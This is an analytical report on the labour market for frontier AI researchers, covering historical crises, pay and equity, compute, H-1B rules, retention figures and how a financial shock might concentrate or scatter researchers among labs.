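In 2001 Physics Today reported that Bell Labs had about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999. Lucent then cut its research and development spending by 34% in fiscal 2002, according to The Vindicator's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory*. Federico Capasso, the head of physical research, moved to Harvard in 2003. He said in *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (Feder, 2008) that companies could no longer afford long-term research far from their business.

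### Firms outside technology

*Thy Bust, My Boom*, which Bai, Li and Ma presented at the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, uses US Census records to look for where technology workers went when they left the industry. It covers non-technology firms near mass layoffs that took place between 2001 and 2004. A mass layoff was a cut of at least 30% in one year at a high-tech firm with more than 50 employees in the area. The researchers matched each non-technology firm with up to four others of similar size and age, in the same industry but in areas without such layoffs, and followed them from five years before the layoffs to three years after.

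Employment at the nearby firms grew by 2.5% relative to the matched firms. The growth came mainly from small and young firms, with increases of 3.4% at firms with 11 to 50 employees and 4% at firms less than three years old. Firms with more than 50 employees had no statistically clear change. Bai and colleagues suggest that small firms had been unable to compete for technology workers during the boom, while larger firms could already hire them. Financial firms also hired many of the displaced workers but did not grow faster than financial firms elsewhere, perhaps because they would have recruited such people anyway.

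These figures measure total employment, not the number of technology workers hired. The researchers calculate that 2.5% amounts to about a million extra jobs. The American information technology sector lost about 403,300 jobs between March 2001 and April 2004, so even if non-technology firms had hired that many displaced workers, those hires would account for less than half of the extra jobs. Most of the new employees may not have been displaced technology workers, or something else about these areas may have helped their firms grow.

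A separate set of records, covering 27 states, does follow individuals. The workers who moved to non-technology firms were younger, less educated and lower-paid than those who stayed at the high-tech firms, and had spent less time with their employer. This matches the Sphere Institute's finding about skill and resembles the downturn of 2022 and 2023, when entry-level workers were the most likely to leave technology. Frontier researchers are at the opposite end of the skill range, so the growth of small non-technology firms is weak evidence of where they would go.

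The study is more useful on what happens when skilled people join employers with less equipment. Firms with 11 to 50 employees spent more on machinery and software after the layoffs. Over nine years, their revenue rose by about 20% and their revenue per worker by 16%, relative to the matched firms. Firms with fewer than ten employees also hired but cut their spending on equipment, and their revenue per worker fell by about 10%. Among these smallest firms, those that hired more skilled people did better. These results exclude firms that closed within a year of the layoffs, which probably makes the outcomes look a little better than they were.

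### Which employers still had money?

During the Depression, inventors moved to large companies, but in 2002 scientists left one of the largest companies in America. The difference makes more sense when you consider who could still pay for their work.

| Crisis | Short of money | Still able to pay | Where people went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | Local investors, and so independent inventors and new companies | Established companies with income from existing products | Large companies, especially people starting out |
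| AT&T Labs, 2002 | AT&T | Universities, government agencies, Microsoft and Google | Mostly universities, among those with known destinations |
| Dot-com bust in general | Many technology firms | Surviving technology firms and firms in other industries | The more skilled often stayed in technology; many others left it |

Employers need money to hire researchers, but their total wealth is a poor guide to whether they will pay for research. Lucent still spent $2.3 billion on research and development in the year it made its 34% cut, and AT&T spent $254 million in the year it dismissed half of its core researchers. Both had decided to spend their remaining money on work that would pay off soon. In a crisis, researchers therefore need to know whether an employer will keep funding their kind of work, which is harder to judge than its size or profits.

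The cost of the work also limits where people can do it. A machine-learning researcher in 2002 could continue at any of dozens of universities for perhaps $130,000 a year. An inventor in the 1930s whose project needed expensive equipment had to find a company that could buy it, and Nanda and Nicholas's results suggest that even some large companies could not. A crisis is therefore more likely to concentrate people at fewer employers when their work is expensive.

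The dispersal of AT&T's researchers also began to reverse much sooner than the Depression's effects did. By October 2005, Yahoo was planning a group of research labs with an estimated budget of $100 million a year, about as much as AT&T Labs had spent in its best years. Ron Brachman was to run the New York lab. Independent inventors had no such recovery, perhaps because the rising cost and complexity of technology was already pushing them into companies when the crisis began. If so, the effects of a crisis last longest when it moves people in the direction they were already going.

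## What draws AI researchers to one employer over another?

Most of the frontier researchers who made news by changing jobs in 2025 and 2026 had several companies competing to hire them, unlike AT&T's scientists, who lost their jobs in 2002 because their employer no longer wanted to pay for their work. The choices made by researchers in 2025 and 2026 are some of the best evidence of what they care about, but they chose during a boom, and people may care about different things when money is short.

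Few researchers have publicly explained why they moved. Most of what we know about their motives comes from colleagues, recruiters and journalists, or from comparing what the employers offered. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), top researchers weigh the money, the computing power, each company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly. Foreign researchers in the United States also have to consider their work permits.

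### Cash pay

Top AI pay was high long before the current boom. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts DeepMind's staffing costs at about $345,000 per employee in 2014, when Google bought it, and the pay packages of top-level software engineers at more than $700,000 around 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that in the summer of 2025 Meta offered more than $100 million for the first year alone, and up to $300 million over four years, though these were its largest offers, made to the most sought-after people. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year.

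In late June 2025 Meta hired four OpenAI researchers, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, for its new superintelligence group, Fortune reported. None of the four commented, but pay is the most likely explanation. OpenAI had leading models and plenty of computing power, while Meta had lost most of the people who built Llama, so Meta's clearest advantage was how much it could pay.

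High pay was less effective at keeping people than at recruiting them. Axios reported that several of the researchers Meta had recruited at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, joined Meta late in 2025 and was leaving by the following September. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse models. A second fortune probably changes a researcher's life much less than the first, so an employer that recruits someone with a huge offer may need something else to keep them.

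Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers to his staff. He argued that doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and said that employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay with job applicants either. Anthropic's employees also owned shares that were becoming much more valuable, so their decision to stay doesn't necessarily mean that cash matters little.

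Some researchers want to be paid soon. Axios reported that they worry their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of developing models. If they are right, a large sum this year is worth much more than the promise of a similar salary in four years.

### Shares, and when researchers can sell them

Much of a top researcher's pay comes in shares. Nolan wrote that OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and equity increases of $20 million or more to stop employees from joining Safe Superintelligence, a new lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

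Employees of Google or Meta can normally sell their shares on the stock market once they vest. According to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026), both companies have given AI researchers large packages that vest quickly, sometimes within months. Employees of a private company usually have to wait to sell until the company goes public, is bought, or arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff.

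Anthropic was planning a tender offer in February 2026 at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). When it took place, employees sold fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Many employees evidently preferred shares to cash, probably because they expected the price to rise. This helps Anthropic retain them for as long as they expect further gains, but it also means they would lose a lot in a crash.

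Shares in a company that is about to go public are especially attractive because the wait to sell them is short and the price may still jump. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow next year. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that such shares were one reason people had left the lab.

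Established independent labs have been able to offer an unusually good combination of potential growth in share value and opportunities to sell. Alphabet's shares are easy to sell but unlikely to rise tenfold in a few years. A new lab's shares might rise that much, but its employees may never be able to sell them.

The departures from Thinking Machines fit this account. In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. The following January, co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz and founding team member Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and described OpenAI's offers as "insane packages". The researcher suspected that OpenAI also wanted to disrupt the startup's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing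 founders leave.

There were causes besides money. Murati had fired Zoph. According to Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, a news report said she told staff the reason was unethical conduct, but Zoph denies this and says she fired him because she discovered he already planned to leave. Some employees had also been frustrated that the company had no clear plan for its products.

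OpenAI did not keep either co-founder for long. Zoph had left again by June 2026. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz joined Meta in August. It was his third change of employer in about two years.

### Comparing two offers

Suppose a new lab offers a researcher $0.5 million a year in cash and $10 million of shares, which vest at $2.5 million a year. The shares have a 30% chance of paying out in full and are otherwise worthless, so on average they are worth $0.75 million a year and the whole offer is worth $1.25 million a year. An incumbent offers $1 million a year, half in cash and half in shares that the researcher can sell as they vest. The new lab's offer is better, as long as the researcher doesn't mind the risk.

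Then investors become cautious, and the chance that the new lab's shares will pay out falls to 10%.

| Invented case | New lab's offer, per year | Incumbent's offer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $1.25 million | $1 million |
| New lab's chance falls to 10%; incumbent's shares hold their value | $0.75 million | $1 million |
| New lab's chance falls to 10%; incumbent's shares fall 30% | $0.75 million | $0.85 million |
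| New lab's chance falls to 10%; incumbent's shares fall 60% | $0.75 million | $0.70 million |

The cash is the same in both offers, so only the shares matter. The new lab's shares are worth $2.5 million multiplied by the chance of a payout, and the incumbent's are worth $0.5 million minus any loss in value. If the incumbent's shares hold their value, the new lab needs a 20% chance of a payout to match them. With a 10% chance, its offer is worth more only if the incumbent's shares lose more than half their value.

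These are averages of very different outcomes. At 10%, the researcher has a 90% chance of ending up with only the cash. Somebody with a mortgage and no savings would probably choose the incumbent even in the last row of the table, while somebody who already has $50 million might not care about the difference.

The example also assumes that the incumbent has already granted its shares. A company usually sets a new recruit's share package in dollars, so after a crash the recruit gets more shares for the same $0.5 million. The loss falls on people who joined earlier and are still waiting for their shares to vest. An incumbent whose share price has collapsed may therefore find it easier to hire new researchers than to keep its current ones, unless it gives the current ones more shares to make up for the fall.

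### Research compute

Most new labs have an advantage in research compute because they have few customers, so they can devote nearly all their capacity to research. Established labs often complain that they don't have enough data centre capacity to run long-term research, train their next models and serve existing users at the same time. But a new lab may struggle to get as many chips as it wants, since Nvidia gives priority to customers that buy in bulk, according to Kahn and Goldman. Google has less of this problem because it designs its own chips.

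Thinking Machines had a lot of money for its size. Nolan reported that early in 2025 it had about 60 people, 20 of them from OpenAI. Even if it had doubled by July, the $2 billion it raised that month came to almost $17 million a person. But a large training run costs the same however many people work on it, so a researcher who wants to train the biggest models needs an employer with a very large total budget.

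Other kinds of research need much less. When Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, left in the summer of 2026, she cited her health and a wish for a more focused job. Axios reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, or AI systems that help build their successors. OpenAI has its own frontier models to experiment on, which may have been part of the attraction. But Kahn reported that a new lab, Recursive Superintelligence, has already published results on the subject using fairly small models and small, fixed budgets. One of its experiments improved processing time by 18% across 235 computing tasks.

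The evidence that compute caused any of these moves is weaker than the evidence about pay. Researchers often say they care about compute, and Kahn and Goldman consider it a possible reason for leaving Thinking Machines, but no one who left has publicly given it as the reason. The departures from Meta in 2022 and 2023 are stronger evidence, since a shortage of computing power for language models was one of the complaints there. Researchers care about how much compute is available for their own project, which outsiders can rarely see.

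### Work permits

Many foreign researchers in the United States hold an H-1B permit, which ties the right to work to a particular employer. A holder who loses the job can currently stay for up to 60 days or until the permit expires, whichever comes first. During that time the holder can look for another employer to apply for a new permit, but the 60 days do not themselves include permission to work. The government can shorten the period in individual cases, and a worker can use it only once per permit. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Shen (2026) explains in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* that the rule took effect in January 2017.

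On September 11, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed to abolish this 60-day grace period. The plan had passed a White House review in August (Gulf News, *US moves closer to ending 60-day H-1B grace period*, 2026). The proposal could allow the government to treat some foreign workers as removable as soon as they stop working for the employer linked to their permit (de Guzman, *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*, 2026). The department argues that permission to stay should end when the job that justified it ends. The Chamber objects that the change would push skilled people out of the country and split up families after a single job loss. The grace period still applies until the department issues a final rule.

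The change would also affect other permits that frontier researchers use. The Straits Times' *Trump administration proposes axing grace period for H-1B visa holders* (2026) lists the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, the L-1 for staff transferring from a company's offices abroad, and the TN for Canadian and Mexican professionals.

Even 60 days is tight for many laid-off technology workers, some of whom needed more than three months to find a new job in 2022. A frontier researcher with several offers could probably find a job in a week, but the new employer would still need time to prepare an application. Without a grace period, even a week's gap could be a problem.

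The proposal could therefore make researchers leave struggling labs earlier. Those who stay until the lab closes might have to leave the country, so it would be safer to find the next job before resigning, which requires no grace period. The proposal would also make large employers more attractive, because they seldom close without warning and have immigration lawyers. Founding a company would become riskier, since the founder's right to stay might depend on the startup's survival.

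These are predictions about a downturn, and the recent moves are a poor guide to how much permits would matter if labs began to close. Visas play no part in Kahn and Goldman's account of the departures from Thinking Machines or in Kahn's account of those from DeepMind, but people who move directly from one rich employer to another have little need of a grace period.

### Belief in the work and its leaders

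Some researchers leave because they disagree with their employer about how quickly to release products. Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, publicly criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Nolan. Kahn reports that Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 out of frustration that it was slow to turn the chatbot he had helped build into a product. A company can't satisfy both researchers who want faster releases and those who want more caution, so some would still move between labs even if every lab paid the same.

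John Jumper's move is harder to explain. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and left for Anthropic in June 2026. Kahn, who has interviewed him many times, doubts that Jumper would have gone unless he thought the scientific opportunity was better. Amodei had recently said that Anthropic intended to do more in biology. But Jumper has given no public reason, and Kahn also points out how much money an Anthropic employee could make when the company goes public.

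DeepMind had meanwhile become less appealing to some scientists. It tightened its publication rules in 2025, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and focused more on Gemini, its main commercial model. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors over the previous year, some of them to Gemini projects. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 have left DeepMind. Two of them, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic, so researchers may also be drawn by the chance to keep working with a particular colleague.

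Anthropic's interviews include questions about whether applicants would put its mission ahead of its share price. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero, according to Axios. The answers may not be very reliable. Some applicants pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and Amodei has worried that newer employees are joining for the wrong reasons.

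Turning down more money is better evidence that researchers believe in their employer than saying so in an interview. Some Anthropic employees turned down offers from Meta, but they may not have given up much, since their shares were rising quickly. Few people have had to choose between an employer they believed in and a clearly better-paid job elsewhere while their shares were losing value. A crash would force many researchers to make that choice.

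### When a richer company buys the lab

In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab. More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on xAI's Grok models have since left, as have all of its co-founders except Musk, according to The Information. Some went to Meta and others to Thinking Machines, a new lab that was losing its own founders but could still recruit from a lab in turmoil.

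The 50 include people the company laid off or fired as well as people who resigned, with no breakdown, so it is unclear how many would have stayed if they could. Money alone doesn't seem to explain the resignations, since SpaceX went public in June and its shares were about to become much easier to sell.

Google had a similar experience with Shazeer. He left in 2021 and co-founded the chatbot startup Character.ai. He returned in August 2024 in a deal that included a reported $2.7 billion payment to license the startup's technology, and became a co-leader of Gemini. Less than two years later, in June 2026, he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, as exchange4media's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join OpenAI* (2026) noted. Shazeer was probably already worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so Kahn doubts that money explains this move either.

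Acquisitions are one of the fastest ways to concentrate researchers in a few companies. Nvidia recently took on the team behind Essential AI, a startup whose researchers included Ashish Vaswani. But researchers who joined a small lab to work for its founders, or to avoid a large company, may leave the buyer once the founders have gone or their shares have vested.

### From incumbents to independent labs

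Nearly half the people OpenAI hired in the past three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft, and about a quarter came from Google alone, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, which summarises a Business Insider analysis. TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026) identifies the source of the data as Live Data Technologies, a workforce data firm. These figures cover all hires, including executives such as Slack's former chief executive, so the share among researchers may be quite different. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and many of them probably do not work on training models.

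Two firms have measured how well the labs keep their people. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to calculate how many employees were still with a company two years after joining. Zeki, whose figures Nolan reported, counted how many researchers and advanced engineers joined and how many left.

| Employer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each person who left (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
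|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 | Not given |

The difference between Anthropic and DeepMind in SignalFire's figures is too small to mean much. Anthropic had hired so few people by 2023 that two percentage points would be only a handful of them. The Meta figure covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also cautions that retention at young companies is difficult to judge because their histories are short.

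SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. If these ratios compare the number of moves in each direction, they exaggerate Anthropic's appeal, because the larger lab has more people who could leave. Given the sizes of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2023, an eight-to-one ratio of moves would make an OpenAI employee only about three times as likely to switch as an Anthropic employee, though that would still be a clear advantage for Anthropic.

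Rapid growth also raises the number of hires for each leaver. If Anthropic and OpenAI each grew in 2025 at their average rate since 2022, Anthropic hired about 159 people and lost 7 for every 100 researchers and engineers it had at the start of the year, while OpenAI hired about 118 and lost 21. On that assumption, Anthropic lost a much smaller share of its people, even allowing for its growth. Part of the difference may come from how new its staff were, as few people leave a job before their first shares vest.

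Incumbents are not running out of researchers. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) places Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon among the best companies at keeping top engineers. DeepMind still hires about two people for each one it loses. Zeki describes it as having a net loss in language models and related systems, because specialists in them made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. But with two joiners for every leaver, DeepMind would gain about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, so their number may be growing even if their share of the staff is shrinking.

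DeepMind's problem is who has left, since its 31 joiners would have to be very good to make up for losing a co-leader of Gemini. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on the Monday after Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures, which suggests investors agreed, although markets were generally weak that week. Even a small part of that lost market value would far exceed any researcher's pay package.

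Google could match almost anyone on cash and compute, so neither explains these losses well. New labs, which usually have less of both, have also struggled to keep their founders. A lab probably needs plenty of money and compute to compete for leading researchers, but once several labs have enough, other things decide where people go. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had better models than Google on many benchmarks, less bureaucracy by many employees' accounts, and shares that could still multiply in value. A crash could quickly make those shares less attractive, but would not by itself reduce Google's bureaucracy.

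## Would a financial shock today concentrate or scatter frontier researchers?

The answer depends on whose money disappears. A financial shock could hit new labs alone, everyone who builds AI, or every company that borrows.

| Shock | Who must cut | Who can still hire | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital for new labs stops | New labs, as their cash runs out | Incumbents, independent labs and the richest new labs | Concentration, over a year or two |
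| AI valuations fall and hit independent labs and incumbents together | OpenAI first, then any lab with large fixed bills; incumbents slow their building | Microsoft and perhaps other incumbents, selectively; some employers outside AI | The most sought-after researchers concentrate and many others scatter |
| Credit tightens across the economy | Heavy borrowers, and companies in most industries whose customers spend less | Companies with large profits or savings | Few moves at first, mostly towards incumbents |

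None of these shocks has yet happened to the frontier labs, so the last column is a judgement based on company accounts and earlier crises.

### If venture capital for new labs stops

Investors put $94.3 billion into 119 new labs between 2024 and September 2026, according to a report by the venture capital firm Leonis Capital that appeared in Chinese on the news site Sina. That is an average of about $790 million per lab, though a few huge rounds probably account for much of the total. Most of these labs had no revenue and some had no product.

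Investors are still funding startups. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop has raised $1.2 billion in its first round and hired 43 people, according to Financial Times reporting in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Total American venture funding was only 5.8% lower in September 2026 than a year earlier (AlleyWatch, 2026). In New York, ten rounds of at least $100 million made up 69% of that month's funding, so a few favoured startups can raise a lot while others struggle.

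If funding did stop, a lab with money in the bank would not have to dismiss anyone at once. How long it lasted would depend mainly on its computing bill. Suppose a lab has $1.2 billion and 43 staff who cost $2 million each per year, or $86 million in total. It could last just over four years if it spent $200 million a year on computing power, but only about 13 months if it spent $1 billion. The salary and computing figures are invented, but they show that a new lab could keep its researchers for years by running smaller experiments, though people who had joined to train large models might leave anyway.

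Leonis's account of how investors value new labs suggests another weakness. Biotech companies also spend years on research before they earn anything, but investors can revalue them each time a drug passes or fails a clinical trial. A new lab has few such checkpoints. Its valuation depends instead on who founded it, who has agreed to join and how keenly other investors are bidding. Leonis compares the process to an auction of people leaving large companies. Each departure would therefore make the next funding round harder to raise, much as in Hoffmann and Vladimirov's model of worker runs.

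Incumbents and independent labs would still be hiring and could take on whole teams, as Nvidia did with Essential AI's. Researchers at Google or OpenAI who had planned to start a lab would also have to stay. This might matter more than the closures, because a halt to new labs would affect everyone at the larger ones. If each of the 119 new labs had 43 staff, they would employ about 5,100 people, many of whom are not frontier researchers.

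Analysts have written far more about how a crash would affect share prices than about where staff would go. Leonis comes closest to a forecast. It thinks venture capitalists, strategic investors (companies with a commercial interest in the work) and governments will each move their money to the labs that suit their own idea of a good return, and it does not expect a total collapse.

If Leonis is right, some new labs would survive with different backers, and their researchers might not move. But a lab that relied on money from Nvidia or Google would still count as a separate employer, so employment records would understate how many researchers depended on a few companies. Government funds might instead want the research done in their own countries, which would spread researchers geographically.

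### Do incumbents still have plenty of cash?

As of late 2026, incumbents no longer have the surplus cash that the usual argument for concentration assumes. The table shows the cash their businesses generated, what they spent on buildings and equipment, and the difference, called free cash flow.

| Incumbent | Period | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
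| Microsoft | July to September 2026 | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

The Microsoft figures come from *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026), and the Alphabet figures from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Meta's operating cash flow comes from a Chinese report, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Amazon (2026) published its operating and free cash flow, and the capital spending in the table is the difference between them.

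These four companies and Oracle together spent $14 billion more on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 than their operations brought in. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Ehsan points out that their combined capital spending had never before exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. They also cut share buybacks by 83%, so they have already used one of the easiest ways to save money.

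But they are short of cash because they are building so much, not because their businesses are failing. At the rates in the table, Alphabet could close its cash shortfall by cutting capital spending by about 18%, Amazon by 20% and Meta by 6%. Some of this spending would be hard to cancel, since the five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Alphabet's shortfall is also about to grow, because its plan for 2026 requires another $63 billion to $73 billion of capital spending in the last quarter.

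Elite researchers cost very little compared with technology firms' capital spending. If a thousand of them, the top of the range in the Reuters estimates, earned $10 million each, they would cost $10 billion a year. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will total more than $700 billion in 2026, according to *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). The researchers' pay would equal less than 1.5% of that sum.

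Incumbents can also pay partly in shares, which takes no cash up front. Alphabet's share-based pay rose 36% in a year, to $8.6 billion in the third quarter. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay employees and make acquisitions, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). If share prices fell, such offers would cost existing shareholders more, but firms could still make them.

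Microsoft is the safest of the four by these measures. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to stay positive through the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, though quarterly capital spending should soon pass $50 billion. Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). Its large legal bills include about $18 billion over ten years to settle with American states and a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico that it plans to appeal (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

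### If AI valuations fall

A collapse in AI company valuations would hit OpenAI much harder than Anthropic, at least at first. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). It was therefore spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned, and covering the difference with investors' money or its savings.

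Anthropic was close to breaking even on its operations in the third quarter, with a loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its risk comes from about $895 billion of future spending commitments, 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. At least $44.9 billion of that is for computing power from Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033, or nearly $7 billion a year, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computing power. If customers cut back after a crash, Anthropic's income could fall much faster than its bills.

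Neither lab could solve such a problem by laying off researchers, because computing costs so much more than researchers do. A lab in distress would do better to renegotiate its computing contracts, drop projects or sell itself. Frontier researchers would then be more likely to resign, or to move as part of an acquisition, than to be laid off. The most able might leave first, as they did in Sweden's failing firms.

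The incumbents would suffer at the same time, because they own parts of the labs and sell them computing power. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments in the third quarter. In *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, Gerut (2026) reported that the analyst Luke Lango linked the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX, which owns xAI. A year earlier, Amazon had gained $9.5 billion on paper from its investments in Anthropic. Paper losses do not use up cash, but a cloud supplier loses income when a lab stops paying its bill.

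Investors are already more nervous about the spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on October 28, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. The company had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, and Lango complained that it was funding AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Meta's shares fell 7% the day after its results. Phillips argues that the health of the AI boom depends on continued funding from capital markets.

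Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, was more reassuring, telling investors that they care "so much more about EPS than FCF" (earnings per share than free cash flow). A new data centre reduces free cash flow immediately, but companies spread its cost over several years when they calculate earnings. If Schilsky is right, incumbents could keep spending and hiring for some time before investors forced them to stop.

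The effect on concentration would depend on how many of a failing lab's staff joined the other leading labs. Suppose five employers have 30%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10% of all frontier researchers, and one with 20% closes.

| Invented case | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|
| Before the closure | 2,200 |
| The other four employers hire all the researchers, in equal numbers | 2,700 |
| The other four hire half; ten small employers hire the rest | 2,235 |

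Even if half the researchers went to small employers, the field would end up slightly more concentrated, because it would have one fewer large employer. In this example, concentration would fall only if more than about 54% did. If a large lab closed, most of its staff could move to startups and universities without making the field less concentrated.

The surviving employers would probably hire selectively, competing for people who can rescue a failing training run or lead a team. A researcher with a narrower specialty might get no offer from another frontier developer. Since a crash reduces the value of existing staff's share packages more than new recruits', struggling companies might also hire some of each other's researchers.

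### If credit tightens across the economy

More expensive credit would affect the incumbents less than most borrowers, but it now matters to them. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. On October 29 Microsoft priced $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017. In a crisis, both companies could probably still borrow, but at a higher interest rate. New labs with no income could not expect to borrow, and data centre developers that depend on loans might have to delay projects the labs were counting on.

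The larger danger for an incumbent is that its customers would spend less. Of Meta's $64.6 billion in third-quarter revenue, $63.1 billion came from advertising, which companies tend to cut in a recession. If advertising revenue fell by 10%, Meta would lose $6.3 billion a quarter, three times its current cash shortfall. Meta might not have to cut its research budget, because it has other things to cut. It expects its virtual reality business to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, and has said it will move some of that investment to AI.

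A general credit squeeze would also leave researchers with few alternatives. Banks, manufacturers and universities would be short of money themselves, unlike in 2002, when they could hire some of the people technology firms had let go. Researchers would look for safer employers, as job seekers did in 2020, but few might find one that was hiring. In the first year, most people would most likely stay where they are. New graduates would probably do worst, as in 2023.

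Over a longer period, new labs would run out of money but incumbents would not. This suggests that researchers would become more concentrated, more because fewer people and new employers would enter the field than because researchers would move to Google or Microsoft.

### Research cuts at incumbents

Incumbents with money also lay off AI researchers. Axios reported in October 2025 that Meta was cutting roughly 600 posts from its AI division. The cuts fell on FAIR, its fundamental research lab, and on product and infrastructure teams, but spared TBD Lab, which included many of that summer's expensive recruits. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Meta was raising its AI spending at the time, so it was choosing between kinds of researcher rather than saving money on research overall.

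A smaller case followed a year later, in late June 2026, when Meta recruited the staff of the AI safety startup Virtue AI, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. Meta let them go about three months later, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. The company blamed a clash of working styles and said its safety work would continue, according to 전 (2026) in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*. The Virtue AI staff's experience suggests that researchers who join a large company for job security may not find it, though these were safety specialists and not the people who train Meta's largest models.

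Meta made separate, much bigger cuts in the spring of 2026, eliminating about 8,000 jobs, 10% of its workforce, and moving another 7,000 employees to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). It also reorganised its AI research division, but the 8,000 figure covers the whole company and doesn't show how many were researchers.

Meta then considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and having AI agents do their work. It cancelled this second round because the agents did not perform well enough, as Stan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*. These general layoffs are not good evidence that Meta wants fewer frontier researchers, since better AI agents were part of the plan.

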